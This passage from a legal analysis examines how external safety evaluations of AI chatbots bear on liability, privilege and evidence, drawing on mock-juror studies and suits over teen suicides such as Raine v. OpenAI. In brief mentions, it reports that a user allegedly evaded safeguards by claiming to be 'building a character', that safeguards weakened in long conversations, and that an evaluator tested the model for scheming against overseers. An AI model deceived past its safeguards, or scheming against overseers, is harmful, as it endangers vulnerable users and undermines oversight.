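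The leading case on routine safety reviews arose after Kevin Dowling, first mate of the cruise ship *S.S. Independence*, slipped on deck in December 1988 and badly injured his back. He blamed oil leaking from a roller chock, a fitting that stops mooring lines from chafing. The ship's safety committee had discussed the leak in 1987. The company produced heavily redacted excerpts from the minutes of four meetings and withheld the rest. A jury found that the company had not been negligent.

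Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall of the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc* (1992). She wrote that courts that recognise the self-critical analysis privilege generally apply it only if the material comes from the party's own critical self-analysis, the public has a strong interest in the free flow of such information, disclosure would threaten that flow, and the party has kept the material confidential. Hall did not decide whether the privilege exists, but held that it would not cover voluntary, routine reviews done before an accident.

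Her main reason was that companies would keep reviewing safety without a privilege. They want to avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation, and carmakers had continued to test their cars after the punitive award in *Grimshaw*. She also doubted that safety reviews are usually secret, since there is little point in gathering information about hazards and then hiding it. A privilege would also put "a nearly insurmountable barrier" in front of plaintiffs who have to prove malice.

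The carmakers' example is good evidence that firms keep testing, but weaker evidence of how frankly their engineers write up the results. Alder might keep hiring evaluators but ask them to report their worst findings by telephone. Hall would presumably answer that frank reviews prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits, but that is less reassuring to a company that has already found a hazard it cannot quickly fix.

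An outside evaluation fits the proposed privilege especially badly, because another organisation does the analysis. However, Hall accepted that it may be unfair to make a company hand over damaging self-assessments that the government required, so a developer with a legal duty to test might have a slightly better argument for the privilege.

*Dowling* arose under federal maritime law, but state privilege law governs most injury claims against AI developers, even in federal court. California courts would probably reach the same result, because only the legislature can create privileges there, and a state appeals court declined to recognise the self-critical analysis privilege in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996).

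Some trial judges have protected reviews done after an accident. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* cites one who protected the analysis and recommendations in an Amtrak committee's report on a workplace injury. Hall thought it sound to distinguish these reviews from those done before an accident, because fear of disclosure is more likely to discourage people from candidly explaining an accident than from trying to prevent one.

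### Orders about AI developers' records

No court seems to have published a ruling yet on access to a developer's safety evaluations or to the records of its red team, the people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The closest orders come from the copyright suits that authors and news publishers brought against OpenAI in New York.

One ruling concerns Project Giraffe, OpenAI's work on a filter to stop its models from reproducing their training text. OpenAI had to provide a witness to testify on its behalf, but he could not estimate how many evaluations the company had run on the filter. He had prepared for two to five hours and had spoken only to his lawyers. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found this inadequate. OpenAI agreed to three and a half more hours of questioning, and Wang left open the possibility of sanctions,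 including treating certain answers as OpenAI's admissions.

Nobody disputed that the plaintiffs could ask about the evaluations. A family suing over a chatbot's safeguards would have at least as good a reason to ask about safety tests, so Alder should be able to say which tests it ran, on which versions and with what results. If a properly prepared witness still doesn't know, the company may be held to that answer at trial.

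In the same litigation, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), one reason was that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' works could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. If Alder argued that its safeguards generally work, the family could likewise ask for tests and conversations that did not involve the user who died.

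A document produced to the other side can stay confidential, and both the *Capital One* report and the ChatGPT conversations went to the plaintiffs under protective orders. Whether evidence can be kept out of the public court file is a separate question. In December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal a school shooter's conversations with ChatGPT in lawsuits over the killings at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Corley found no specific, compelling reasons for secrecy but allowed redactions of operational guidance on weapons and explosives. A judge might treat an evaluation of biological weapons risks the same way, sealing the dangerous details and leaving the conclusions public.

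### Hearsay and the purpose of the evidence

Once the family has the report, Alder can ask the judge to keep it from the jury. Most states have rules of evidence similar to the federal ones.

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true, so whether a test report is hearsay depends on what the party wants to prove with it. Judges generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement.

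Suppose the evaluator wrote that the safeguards fail in 30 of 100 long conversations. This isn't hearsay if the family offers it to show that Alder's executives were warned before launch, because they were warned even if the figure was wrong, but it is hearsay if the family offers it to prove that the safeguards failed that often. The same distinction applies to a favourable report. Alder can use it to show that its executives honestly relied on it, but using it to prove that the chatbot was safe raises a hearsay problem.

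The legal claim determines which purpose is useful. Alder's reliance on a reassuring report helps answer an accusation of conscious disregard and bears on whether Alder took reasonable care. It helps little against a strict liability claim over the design, because Alder's state of mind does not matter there and Alder needs the result itself to be true. For the family, a warning may be enough to show notice, but a design claim requires proof of the defect.

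The simplest way to get a report admitted for its truth is to call the person who ran the tests as a witness. A party can also use its opponent's own statements, so the family can generally offer messages that Alder's employees wrote about their work, but Alder cannot offer its own staff's assurances this way. An outside evaluator's words count as Alder's only if the evaluator acted as Alder's agent or Alder adopted the finding, for instance by endorsing it in the system card. The family will therefore find it harder to attribute a report to Alder when the evaluator is more independent.

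Another route is the exception for business records, which covers reports that an organisation makes routinely and at the time of the events. An evaluation firm's reports might qualify. But in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's accident statement as a business record, because its main use was in litigation and not in running a railroad. If a developer persuades a judge that its lawyers commissioned a report for litigation, the report becomes harder to introduce as a routine record. If the evaluator is a government body, an exception for public records may cover findings from a legally authorised investigation.

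If an otherwise admissible report is unfairly prejudicial, the judge may exclude it or tell jurors to consider it only as proof that the developer was warned. Jurors who have just read that a chatbot failed 30 times in 100 may find that instruction hard to follow.

### Whether the evaluator's methods are reliable

An expert opinion based on an evaluation must satisfy Rule 702. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the jury, is based on enough data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges may consider whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

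In chatbot cases, much of the argument will be about whether the test conditions matched those of the accident. Opposing lawyers will ask whether the evaluator tested the version the user spoke to, with the same safeguards on, and whether the simulated users behaved like real people. If another AI model graded the replies, they will ask how often its grades agree with those of human experts.

Sample size also limits what an expert can conclude. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 independent trials and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 3 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. The test is therefore good evidence that the rate is below roughly 3 percent, but it does not show that the rate is zero. An expert who told jurors that the safeguards "work" would be claiming more than the data support.

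When a skilled red-teamer breaks the safeguards once, the result proves that they can fail but doesn't show how often. It might support an opinion about the kind of failure and whether a repair was feasible, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how likely harm was.

The family can avoid some of these disputes by offering the report only to show that Alder was warned, because even an imperfect study can put a company on notice. Alder could respond that it saw the flaws at the time and reasonably discounted the finding.

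### Repairs and tests after an injury

Suppose a user dies in August and Alder strengthens the safeguards in September. Under Rule 407, the family cannot use the change to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. According to the official note to the rule, which Hall quoted in *Dowling*, the aim is to encourage people to add safety measures, or at least not to discourage them. Under one exception, the family may be able to use the change to rebut testimony from Alder's witness that no better safeguard was feasible in June.

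Rule 407 depends on the date of the injury, not the date of release. If Alder repairs its own app in September but leaves the old version available to business customers, and someone using a customer's service is hurt in October, the rule does not exclude evidence of the repair from a case over that injury. It can still exclude the same evidence from a case over an injury that happened before the repair.

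California's rule is less favorable to developers. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's highest court held that California's ban on evidence of later repairs does not apply to strict product liability. It reasoned that a mass producer would be unlikely to leave a product unrepaired, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep the evidence out of one case. That reasoning is quite persuasive when applied to a chatbot with millions of users. Plaintiffs with design claims in California's state courts may therefore be able to show jurors each safeguard the developer added later.

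Federal courts disagree about whether Rule 407 excludes evidence of investigations conducted after an injury. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell* (1986), the Tenth Circuit allowed evidence of a stress study conducted after a crash, because the rule covers steps to fix a flaw and not the tests that reveal it. In *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), the Ninth Circuit treated a police department's internal investigation as a remedial measure and upheld its exclusion. If Alder asked its evaluator to repeat the test after the death and the safeguards failed 45 times in 100, a federal court in Denver might let the jury hear the result, while one in San Francisco might exclude it.

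A test run after an injury can have several protections that a pre-release test lacks. Rule 407 may exclude it, a few judges might treat it as privileged self-criticism, and it may count as work product if lawyers commissioned it to prepare for the case.

### Using the favourable report

If a developer relies on its most favourable evaluation before a jury, it can lose any privilege it has claimed over the others. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), Judge Sidney Stein restates the general rule that a party may not rely on privileged communications for its defence and then shield the rest from scrutiny.

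Stein was reviewing an order about two sets of pirated books that OpenAI had used for training and deleted in 2022. OpenAI first told the authors suing it that it had deleted the books "due to their non-use", but later refused to discuss its reasons because lawyers had been involved. Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived privilege, in part because it was in effect claiming good faith by denying wilful infringement. *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes her as wanting to prevent a "selective and potentially misleading presentation of evidence".

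In February 2026 Stein set that ruling aside. He found that the remark about non-use did not waive privilege, because it revealed no legal advice. He also found that OpenAI had not put its state of mind in issue by denying an allegation that the authors had to prove. It would have done so by offering evidence that its employees believed their conduct was lawful, but it had promised not to.

On this reasoning, Alder can deny conscious disregard and challenge the family's evidence without disclosing its lawyers' files. If an executive testifies that the lawyers confirmed the testing met Alder's legal duties, the family can ask to see that advice. If Alder's lawyers commissioned three evaluations and the executive cites only the reassuring one, the family has a strong argument for access to the other two. Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a deliberate waiver extends to undisclosed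 material on the same subject when fairness requires the jury to consider it together with what was disclosed.

Most developers will never face this choice because their routine evaluations are not privileged. A contract that allows the evaluator to publish its findings makes a claim of confidentiality even weaker. The family will already have the unfavourable reports and can cross-examine Alder's witnesses about them. If Alder reads jurors one paragraph of a report, Rule 106 lets the family insist on any other part that in fairness should accompany it.

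The trade-off is sharper for a developer that runs all its testing through its legal department, because it gives up its best evidence of care for a protection that, after *Capital One*, may not hold. It is safer to separate the work, as Target did, into an open evaluation for the people who decide on the release and confidential advice about its legal consequences. But the executives must base their decision on the evaluation. If they read only the lawyers' memo, Alder will have to waive privilege before they can explain at trial why they released the model.

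## Experiments with mock jurors

Researchers can seldom tell from a verdict how much a test report influenced it, because jurors hear all the evidence together and rarely have to explain their decision. To try to isolate the effect of one fact, researchers give people a short description of a case, called a vignette, and change one detail between randomly assigned groups. If the groups reach different verdicts, that detail probably explains the difference.

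None of the experiments described here involved an outside evaluation of a product before release. The closest ones are about companies that weighed a risk and accepted it, a city that declined a precaution, and doctors who disagreed with an AI system.

### Companies that analysed a risk and accepted it

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu. An internal memo comparing the cost of preventing such fires with the value of the lives lost was central to the case. One juror said afterwards that people seemed to be "just like numbers" to the company. The economist W. Kip Viscusi suspected that juries were punishing companies simply for making these comparisons. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he tested the idea on almost 500 adults eligible for jury service.

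Participants read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by redesigning an electrical system, at a cost of $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, but kept the old design. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the problem in new cars. After reading standard instructions on punitive damages, participants decided whether to award any, and how much.

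In one version, the company had done no cost-benefit analysis. In others it had done one, valuing each life either at $800,000, the amount of the court award, or at $3 million, the federal safety regulator's figure at the time. The redesign cost $4 million per life saved, so it failed the test at either value. A sequel with 206 people added two more versions. Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) brings the results together:

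| What the company had done | Participants favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per life | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per life | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that played no part in the design (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved other safety features (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

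The effect on the size of awards is clearer than the effect on their frequency. According to the working paper's abstract, analysis made punitive awards more frequent, but the 2015 account reports no such change for the first study.

The fourth row is only weak evidence that ignoring its evaluator's report would hurt Alder. The gap between 85 and 89 percent is small and comes from two separate samples. The engineer had written a cost-benefit study, not a warning that the car was dangerous. Even the company with no analysis "thought there might be some risk", so it knew more than Birch might if Birch had never tested long conversations.

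It is also unclear whether the participants were punishing the company for knowing about a risk or for putting a price on a life. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million figure acted as an anchor, a number that jurors felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously. An evaluator's report normally contains failure rates and no price per life, so it might not have this effect, although a memo from Alder's finance department could.

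The last row is more encouraging for developers. Those participants learned that earlier analyses had led to stronger doors and better stability controls, and that the company had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. With about a hundred people in each group, the 13-point difference between the two sequel versions is unlikely to be due to chance. If Alder declines one repair, it would help to show what its other tests had led it to fix, though three-quarters of the participants still wanted to punish the carmaker.

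### A precaution judged before and after a flood

Jurors know that someone was hurt before they hear what the defendant knew. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes it from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that anyone who caused an accident was careless.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied hindsight with 76 Stanford undergraduates. The students watched slides and listened to a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice and debris could collect under the bridge and cause the riverbank to flood. Hiring an operator to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under Hand's formula, the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 percent.

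One group played members of a city committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The others played jurors in a lawsuit brought after the city had decided not to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Everyone heard practically the same evidence from the witnesses.

Only 6 of the 25 committee members (24 percent) would have hired the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57 percent) held the city liable for not doing so. About half the jurors heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes. The warning made almost no difference. Of the jurors who heard it, 56 percent found the city liable, compared with 58 percent of the others.

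In every version, the city's disaster commission had warned in a memo that ice could cause a flood and had recommended considering a winter operator. Most committee members did not think the danger justified the expense, but most jurors thought it did. Jurors could likewise decide that a developer should have acted on an evaluator's finding, even if it had respectable reasons for discounting it. But since all participants saw the memo, the experiment does not measure how much the memo hurt the city's defense.

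The city also had reassuring evidence, since the river had never risen to the height of the new bridge in 60 years of records. Jurors might likewise find a clean evaluation less reassuring than the executives who read it before launch did.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Kamin and Rachlinski did not tell the jurors that the plaintiff had the burden of proof, and the two groups had different roles, which can itself affect their answers. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Richard Lempert criticised a later hindsight study by Reid Hastie and Viscusi. Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004) reports that Lempert reanalysed data behind that work and found that people responded differently when told to act as jurors than when told to answer as ordinary citizens.

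### Doctors who overrule an AI system

The closest evidence involving AI concerns doctors who reject advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of US adults and analysed 1,356 responses after removing people who failed comprehension checks. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as large for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that choice.

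The doctor who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose scored highest, at 5.77. The doctor who rejected that advice, and so departed from normal practice, scored lowest, at 3.87. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the doctor scored 5.09 for accepting the advice and 4.55 for rejecting it. Keeping to standard care therefore gave the doctor no extra protection when the AI had advised something else. If jurors treated evaluators' recommendations the same way, a developer that refused a recommended safeguard would get limited help from showing that its rivals did not use it either.

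In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans. The pattern held, but the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. They also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors rated accepting standard advice at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31, so the preference for following such advice is not confined to lay jurors.

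A radiology study offers a closer parallel to an ignored warning. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in the brain. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI had detected the abnormality.

Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes helped the defence. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half the participants sided with the patient, but this fell to a third when they learned how often scans the AI had cleared turned out to be abnormal, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). By analogy, Alder might benefit from telling jurors how often a good evaluator misses a flaw, even though this makes a clean result look less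 impressive. An evaluator's record of false alarms might also help explain why Alder doubted an adverse finding.

In a follow-up, 282 people considered a case in which the AI flagged the scan but the radiologist still saw no bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75 percent found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after the warning. Alder could similarly have its staff record their own assessment before they see the evaluator's report, and then repeat the disputed test. This might not be enough, since more than half the participants still found a breach when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

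The comparison between a radiologist and a developer has several limits. The radiologist honestly concluded that the scan showed no bleed, whereas a developer may believe an adverse finding and launch anyway to meet a deadline, which jurors would probably resent more. The AI's warning was also about one patient's scan, while an evaluator reports how often a model fails across many simulated users. The developer can therefore argue more easily that the finding did not predict this particular death. Finally, participants judged a doctor's care, not whether a company had shown the conscious disregard that can justify punitive damages.

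### What short case descriptions leave out

Vidmar criticises a series of experiments on punitive damages that appeared in a 2002 book Viscusi co-wrote. Exxon, which was appealing a multibillion-dollar punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, funded much of that research. Vidmar mainly objects that participants read very little, and that most of it favoured the plaintiff. In one summary of 13 sentences, only two gave the defence's position.

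Real punitive awards are also much less common than an 85 percent vote would suggest. Vidmar and Mary Rose counted 270 in Florida between 1988 and 2000, only 20 of them in product liability cases. Businesses that had taken normal safety precautions rarely had to pay them. The Florida figures cannot show how a jury would decide on a particular set of facts, but they are a good reason not to read Viscusi's percentages as forecasts. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found Viscusi's result unsurprising after the Pinto controversy but, as Vidmar quotes him, thought the data "too modest" to justify taking punitive damages away from juries.

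The participants in these vignette studies also decided alone. In one experiment that Vidmar discusses, more than 3,000 people deliberated in juries of six, and deliberation generally raised their awards. Vidmar suspects this happened because they had read a summary containing mostly the plaintiff's arguments, which they then repeated to one another. A co-author of a different experiment told him that, in some of its conditions, deliberating juries would award less than individuals. It is therefore hard to predict which way discussion would move a jury that had read an evaluator's report.

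Opposing experts could matter just as much. Alder's expert might say that the evaluator's simulated users were unrealistic, and the family's expert might defend them. Studies that Vidmar cites found that awards often fell when the defence proposed its own figure, so Viscusi's anchoring effect might be weaker at trial. The judge would also give jurors fuller instructions than most vignettes contain, and could reduce an excessive award afterwards, as happened in *Grimshaw*. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than jury-eligible adults.

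Most lawsuits settle before a jury hears them, but the experiments are still relevant because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. However, a vignette cannot measure companies' other reasons for settling.

### An experiment with four conditions

A direct test would give four groups of mock jurors the same case and change only what the developer had learned before launch. In the case, a user dies by suicide after a long conversation in which the chatbot's safeguards failed. In all four versions, the developer's own staff had tested the chatbot and found no serious problem.

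| Condition | What participants learn about the period before launch |
|---|---|
| No external test | The developer relied on its staff's tests. |
| Clean external test | An evaluator also ran 100 long conversations and saw no failures. |
| Adverse finding fixed | The evaluator saw 30 failures in 100. The developer delayed the launch by four weeks and retrained the model, and a repeat of the test showed no failures. |
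| Adverse finding ignored | The evaluator saw 30 failures in 100. The developer launched on time without changes. |

Participants who read about 30 failures will think that the chatbot is more dangerous and that the developer was better informed. To separate these two effects, every version should have the family's expert test the released chatbot after the death with a newer method and report 30 failures in 100. The clean test and the retest were then done honestly but missed the failures, and all four groups judge an equally dangerous product.

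Three comparisons matter most. Comparing a clean test with no test would show whether outside testing protects a developer. Comparing a finding the developer fixed with a clean test would show whether jurors hold the fixed problem against the developer. Comparing a finding the developer ignored with no test would show whether a developer that tests and does nothing about the results fares worse than one that never tested. That answer also affects whether testing is worth its cost to the company.

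Participants should watch a short video trial in which both sides call an expert and have equal time, followed by a judge's instructions. They would then decide whether the developer was negligent, how much compensation to award, and then, under the clear and convincing standard, whether to award punitive damages and how much. To check for hindsight bias, they should also estimate how likely such a death had looked at launch. The researchers should use a pilot study to adjust the facts of the case until about half of the no-test group finds negligence, because Viscusi's starting point of 85 percent left little room for any version to look worse.

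With that starting point, detecting a ten-point difference in each of the three comparisons with 80 percent power needs about 520 usable responses per group, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants, so the researchers should recruit roughly 3,200 people.

A second stage could add deliberation in juries of six. Each jury returns only one verdict, so detecting even a 20-percentage-point difference between two conditions would take about 93 juries per condition, or some 1,100 people in total. It would make sense to use these juries first to study the ignored finding and the missing test.

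## Lawsuits against AI developers so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether external pre-deployment testing is proof of due care. Testing comes up in many lawsuits against AI developers, but most public information about it comes from complaints, which state what plaintiffs hope to prove. Defendants have disclosed much less, and judges have mostly ruled on whether and how the cases can proceed.

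### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The company denied the allegations, according to PolitiFact.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed. She declined at that stage to hold that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, and she treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google, which Garcia accused of helping to develop the technology while aware of its risks.

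Conway was ruling on motions to dismiss. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would make a valid claim. Conway therefore had no reason to consider how well Character Technologies had tested its chatbots. Even an excellent evaluation would rarely help a developer at this stage.

In January 2026, Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google on undisclosed terms. Her trial had been due in November 2026. The case produced no finding about whether the company had been careful. Later plaintiffs can still cite Conway's order, although it does not bind other courts.

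### What the Raines allege about testing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about suicide. He died on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their case contains the most detailed public allegations about a developer's testing, most of them in the *First Amended Complaint* that their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025.

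The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o, the model Adam used, later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to May 13 when he learned that Google would present a new model on May 14. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet that date, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They attribute the one-week figure to press reports.

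| Testing | Who did it | What the Raines allege |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review before launch | OpenAI's preparedness team | A member of the team later called the process "squeezed" |
| Additional red-teaming | Nobody | Altman refused the extra time |
| Tests of GPT-4o with single questions | OpenAI | A 100 percent score on requests for self-harm instructions created an illusion of safety |
| Tests of GPT-4o over several exchanges | OpenAI, which published the result in August 2025 | The score fell to 73.5 percent |
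| Automated scoring of Adam's images | OpenAI's moderation software | An image from his last night scored 0 percent for self-harm risk |
| Audits of high-risk systems | Third parties | OpenAI's safety framework required them, but OpenAI treated the framework as an afterthought |

Nearly all of this testing was internal, but outsiders also tested GPT-4o. OpenAI's system card for the model, published in August 2024, describes red-teaming by more than 100 outside people between March and June, on subjects that included self-harm. Two outside organisations also assessed the model, with METR testing its ability to act autonomously and Apollo Research testing whether it could scheme against the people overseeing it.

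OpenAI could use the card to argue that its testing lasted much longer than a week, although some of the red-teaming happened after launch. The assessments by METR and Apollo would help it less, since they concerned different risks. The card also records that some people in early testing, which included red-teaming, used language suggesting they were bonding with the model. The Raines could present this as an early sign of the emotional dependence they blame for Adam's death. OpenAI could reply that a few friendly remarks fall far short of showing that the model is dangerous to people in crisis.

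### Whether more testing would have helped

Other plaintiffs repeat the allegation about the one-week review most readily, but it may not be the strongest. The Raines themselves describe the preparedness team as evaluating catastrophic risks, so several more weeks of its work might have revealed nothing about self-harm. The same objection applies to the third-party audits, unless the auditors would have looked at how the model treats vulnerable users.

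The kind of test probably matters more than the length of the review. According to the Raines, OpenAI tested GPT-4o by asking one harmful question per conversation and recording the answer, even though it had designed the model for long conversations. If so, OpenAI could have spent months on such tests and still missed problems that emerge only later in a conversation.

GPT-4o scored 73.5 percent when OpenAI tested it over several exchanges, and that result helps the Raines with causation. They can argue that the same test before launch would have revealed the failures and led a careful developer to delay the release or strengthen the safeguards.

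OpenAI has at least two replies. It published the score almost four months after Adam's death, so the score alone cannot prove what OpenAI knew when it released the model. The two scores also come from different sets of test questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. The Raines will need an expert to show that the longer test was feasible in May 2024 and that it resembles Adam's conversations.

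The Raines have better evidence of what OpenAI knew in a blog post the company published on the day they sued. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that it had learned this "over time". The Raines infer that OpenAI discovered the problem either during its shortened review or in the following months. The post does not give the date of the discovery, which is crucial. An engineer's message from 2024 describing the problem would support both the warning claim and punitive damages, but a discovery in June 2025 would come too late to prove that OpenAI ignored a known danger to Adam.

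The Raines also allege, "on information and belief", that OpenAI's internal reports and test data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises after the launch. The phrase means they believe this but do not yet have direct proof. They would have to obtain the reports through discovery.

### Staff departures and Altman's role

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, left a few days later and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The Raines attribute both departures to the rushed release. They also quote an unnamed employee who said of the launch, "We basically failed at the process."

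These statements are weaker evidence than the test scores. Leike complained that his team lacked computing power for its research, which is only loosely related to how ChatGPT should respond to a suicidal teenager. He may also have had several reasons for resigning. His remark might help show the company's general attitude, but a judge could decide that it would prejudice jurors more than inform them. The unnamed employee would be more useful if the Raines could identify that person and call them to testify about what the review left out.

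The allegation about Altman could have larger consequences, because a chief executive is senior enough for his misconduct to expose the company to punitive damages. The Raines would still have to prove that he consciously disregarded a probable danger to users. Their claims include a survival action, the kind of separate claim that Lilly Gray's estate could have brought in the Pinto case.

The family also has a theory that depends less on testing. They allege that five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation". They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of prohibited subjects and told the model to take extra care with it.

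The two theories are in tension. In one part of the complaint, the Raines allege that OpenAI concealed a dangerous flaw, the failure of its safeguards in long conversations. In another, they call that explanation a "distraction" from OpenAI's decision to remove the refusal rule. Plaintiffs may plead alternative theories, and jurors could accept both. But if the changed instruction caused the harm, better tests would have mattered only if a bad result had persuaded OpenAI to change it back.

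### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI stated in its November 2025 answer that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. This is the closest OpenAI comes in the case to a defence based on pre-deployment testing. To persuade a jury, it would have to show who ran the tests, whether they used long conversations, and what counted as a pass. If outsiders took part, OpenAI could answer the accusation that it had evaluated its own model. If the tests consisted of single questions, the Raines would present the pass as further proof that OpenAI had tested the wrong thing.

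Much of OpenAI's answer concerns causation and Adam's own conduct. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, arguing that he had shown signs of suicidal thinking for years and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, because its terms forbid using it for self-harm and require under-18s to have a parent's consent. It invoked Section 230, the federal protection for online platforms that also came up in the KGM trial.

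The 100 referrals could help either side. They show that a safeguard worked at least some of the time, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly recognised a crisis, and the Raines allege that it continued the conversation anyway. Adam exchanged more than 650 messages a day with ChatGPT at his peak, according to the complaint, so jurors would want to know when the referrals came and what ChatGPT wrote afterwards. His parents allege that he got around the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character", an excuse that an evaluator could have tested before release.

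In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively. OpenAI had given the court the transcripts under seal. A jury would see much more of the conversations than the public has, so either side's excerpts are a poor basis for predicting the verdict.

### The coordinated cases in California

Raine is now one of many similar cases. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court combined 12 suits against OpenAI for joint management as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431 (*Order Re*, 2026). Plaintiffs in seven of the cases had requested this with OpenAI's support, but the Raines opposed it.

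Coordination lets one judge handle motions and discovery that the cases have in common. The lawyers who requested it argued that all the plaintiffs were suing the same defendants over the same product and alleging a lack of reasonable safety testing, and that OpenAI would probably raise the same defences each time. OpenAI would then need to produce its records of the GPT-4o launch only once. A ruling on whether jurors may see those records could affect every family in the proceeding.

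Murphy stayed all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over. The stay stopped new discovery motions and further argument about whether the complaints were legally sufficient, but parties who had already begun discovery still had to try to resolve their disagreements about it.

The proceeding had quickly grown to 33 suits by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father describes the effect of Mathias's conversations with ChatGPT in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

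Many of the suits repeat the same claims about testing, so their growing number does not mean there is more evidence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, repeats the claim that OpenAI compressed months of testing into one week, along with Leike's remark and the unnamed employee's account of the launch. If OpenAI's records confirm the one-week figure, all of these plaintiffs will benefit, but many complaints will have the same error if the press reports behind it turn out to be wrong.

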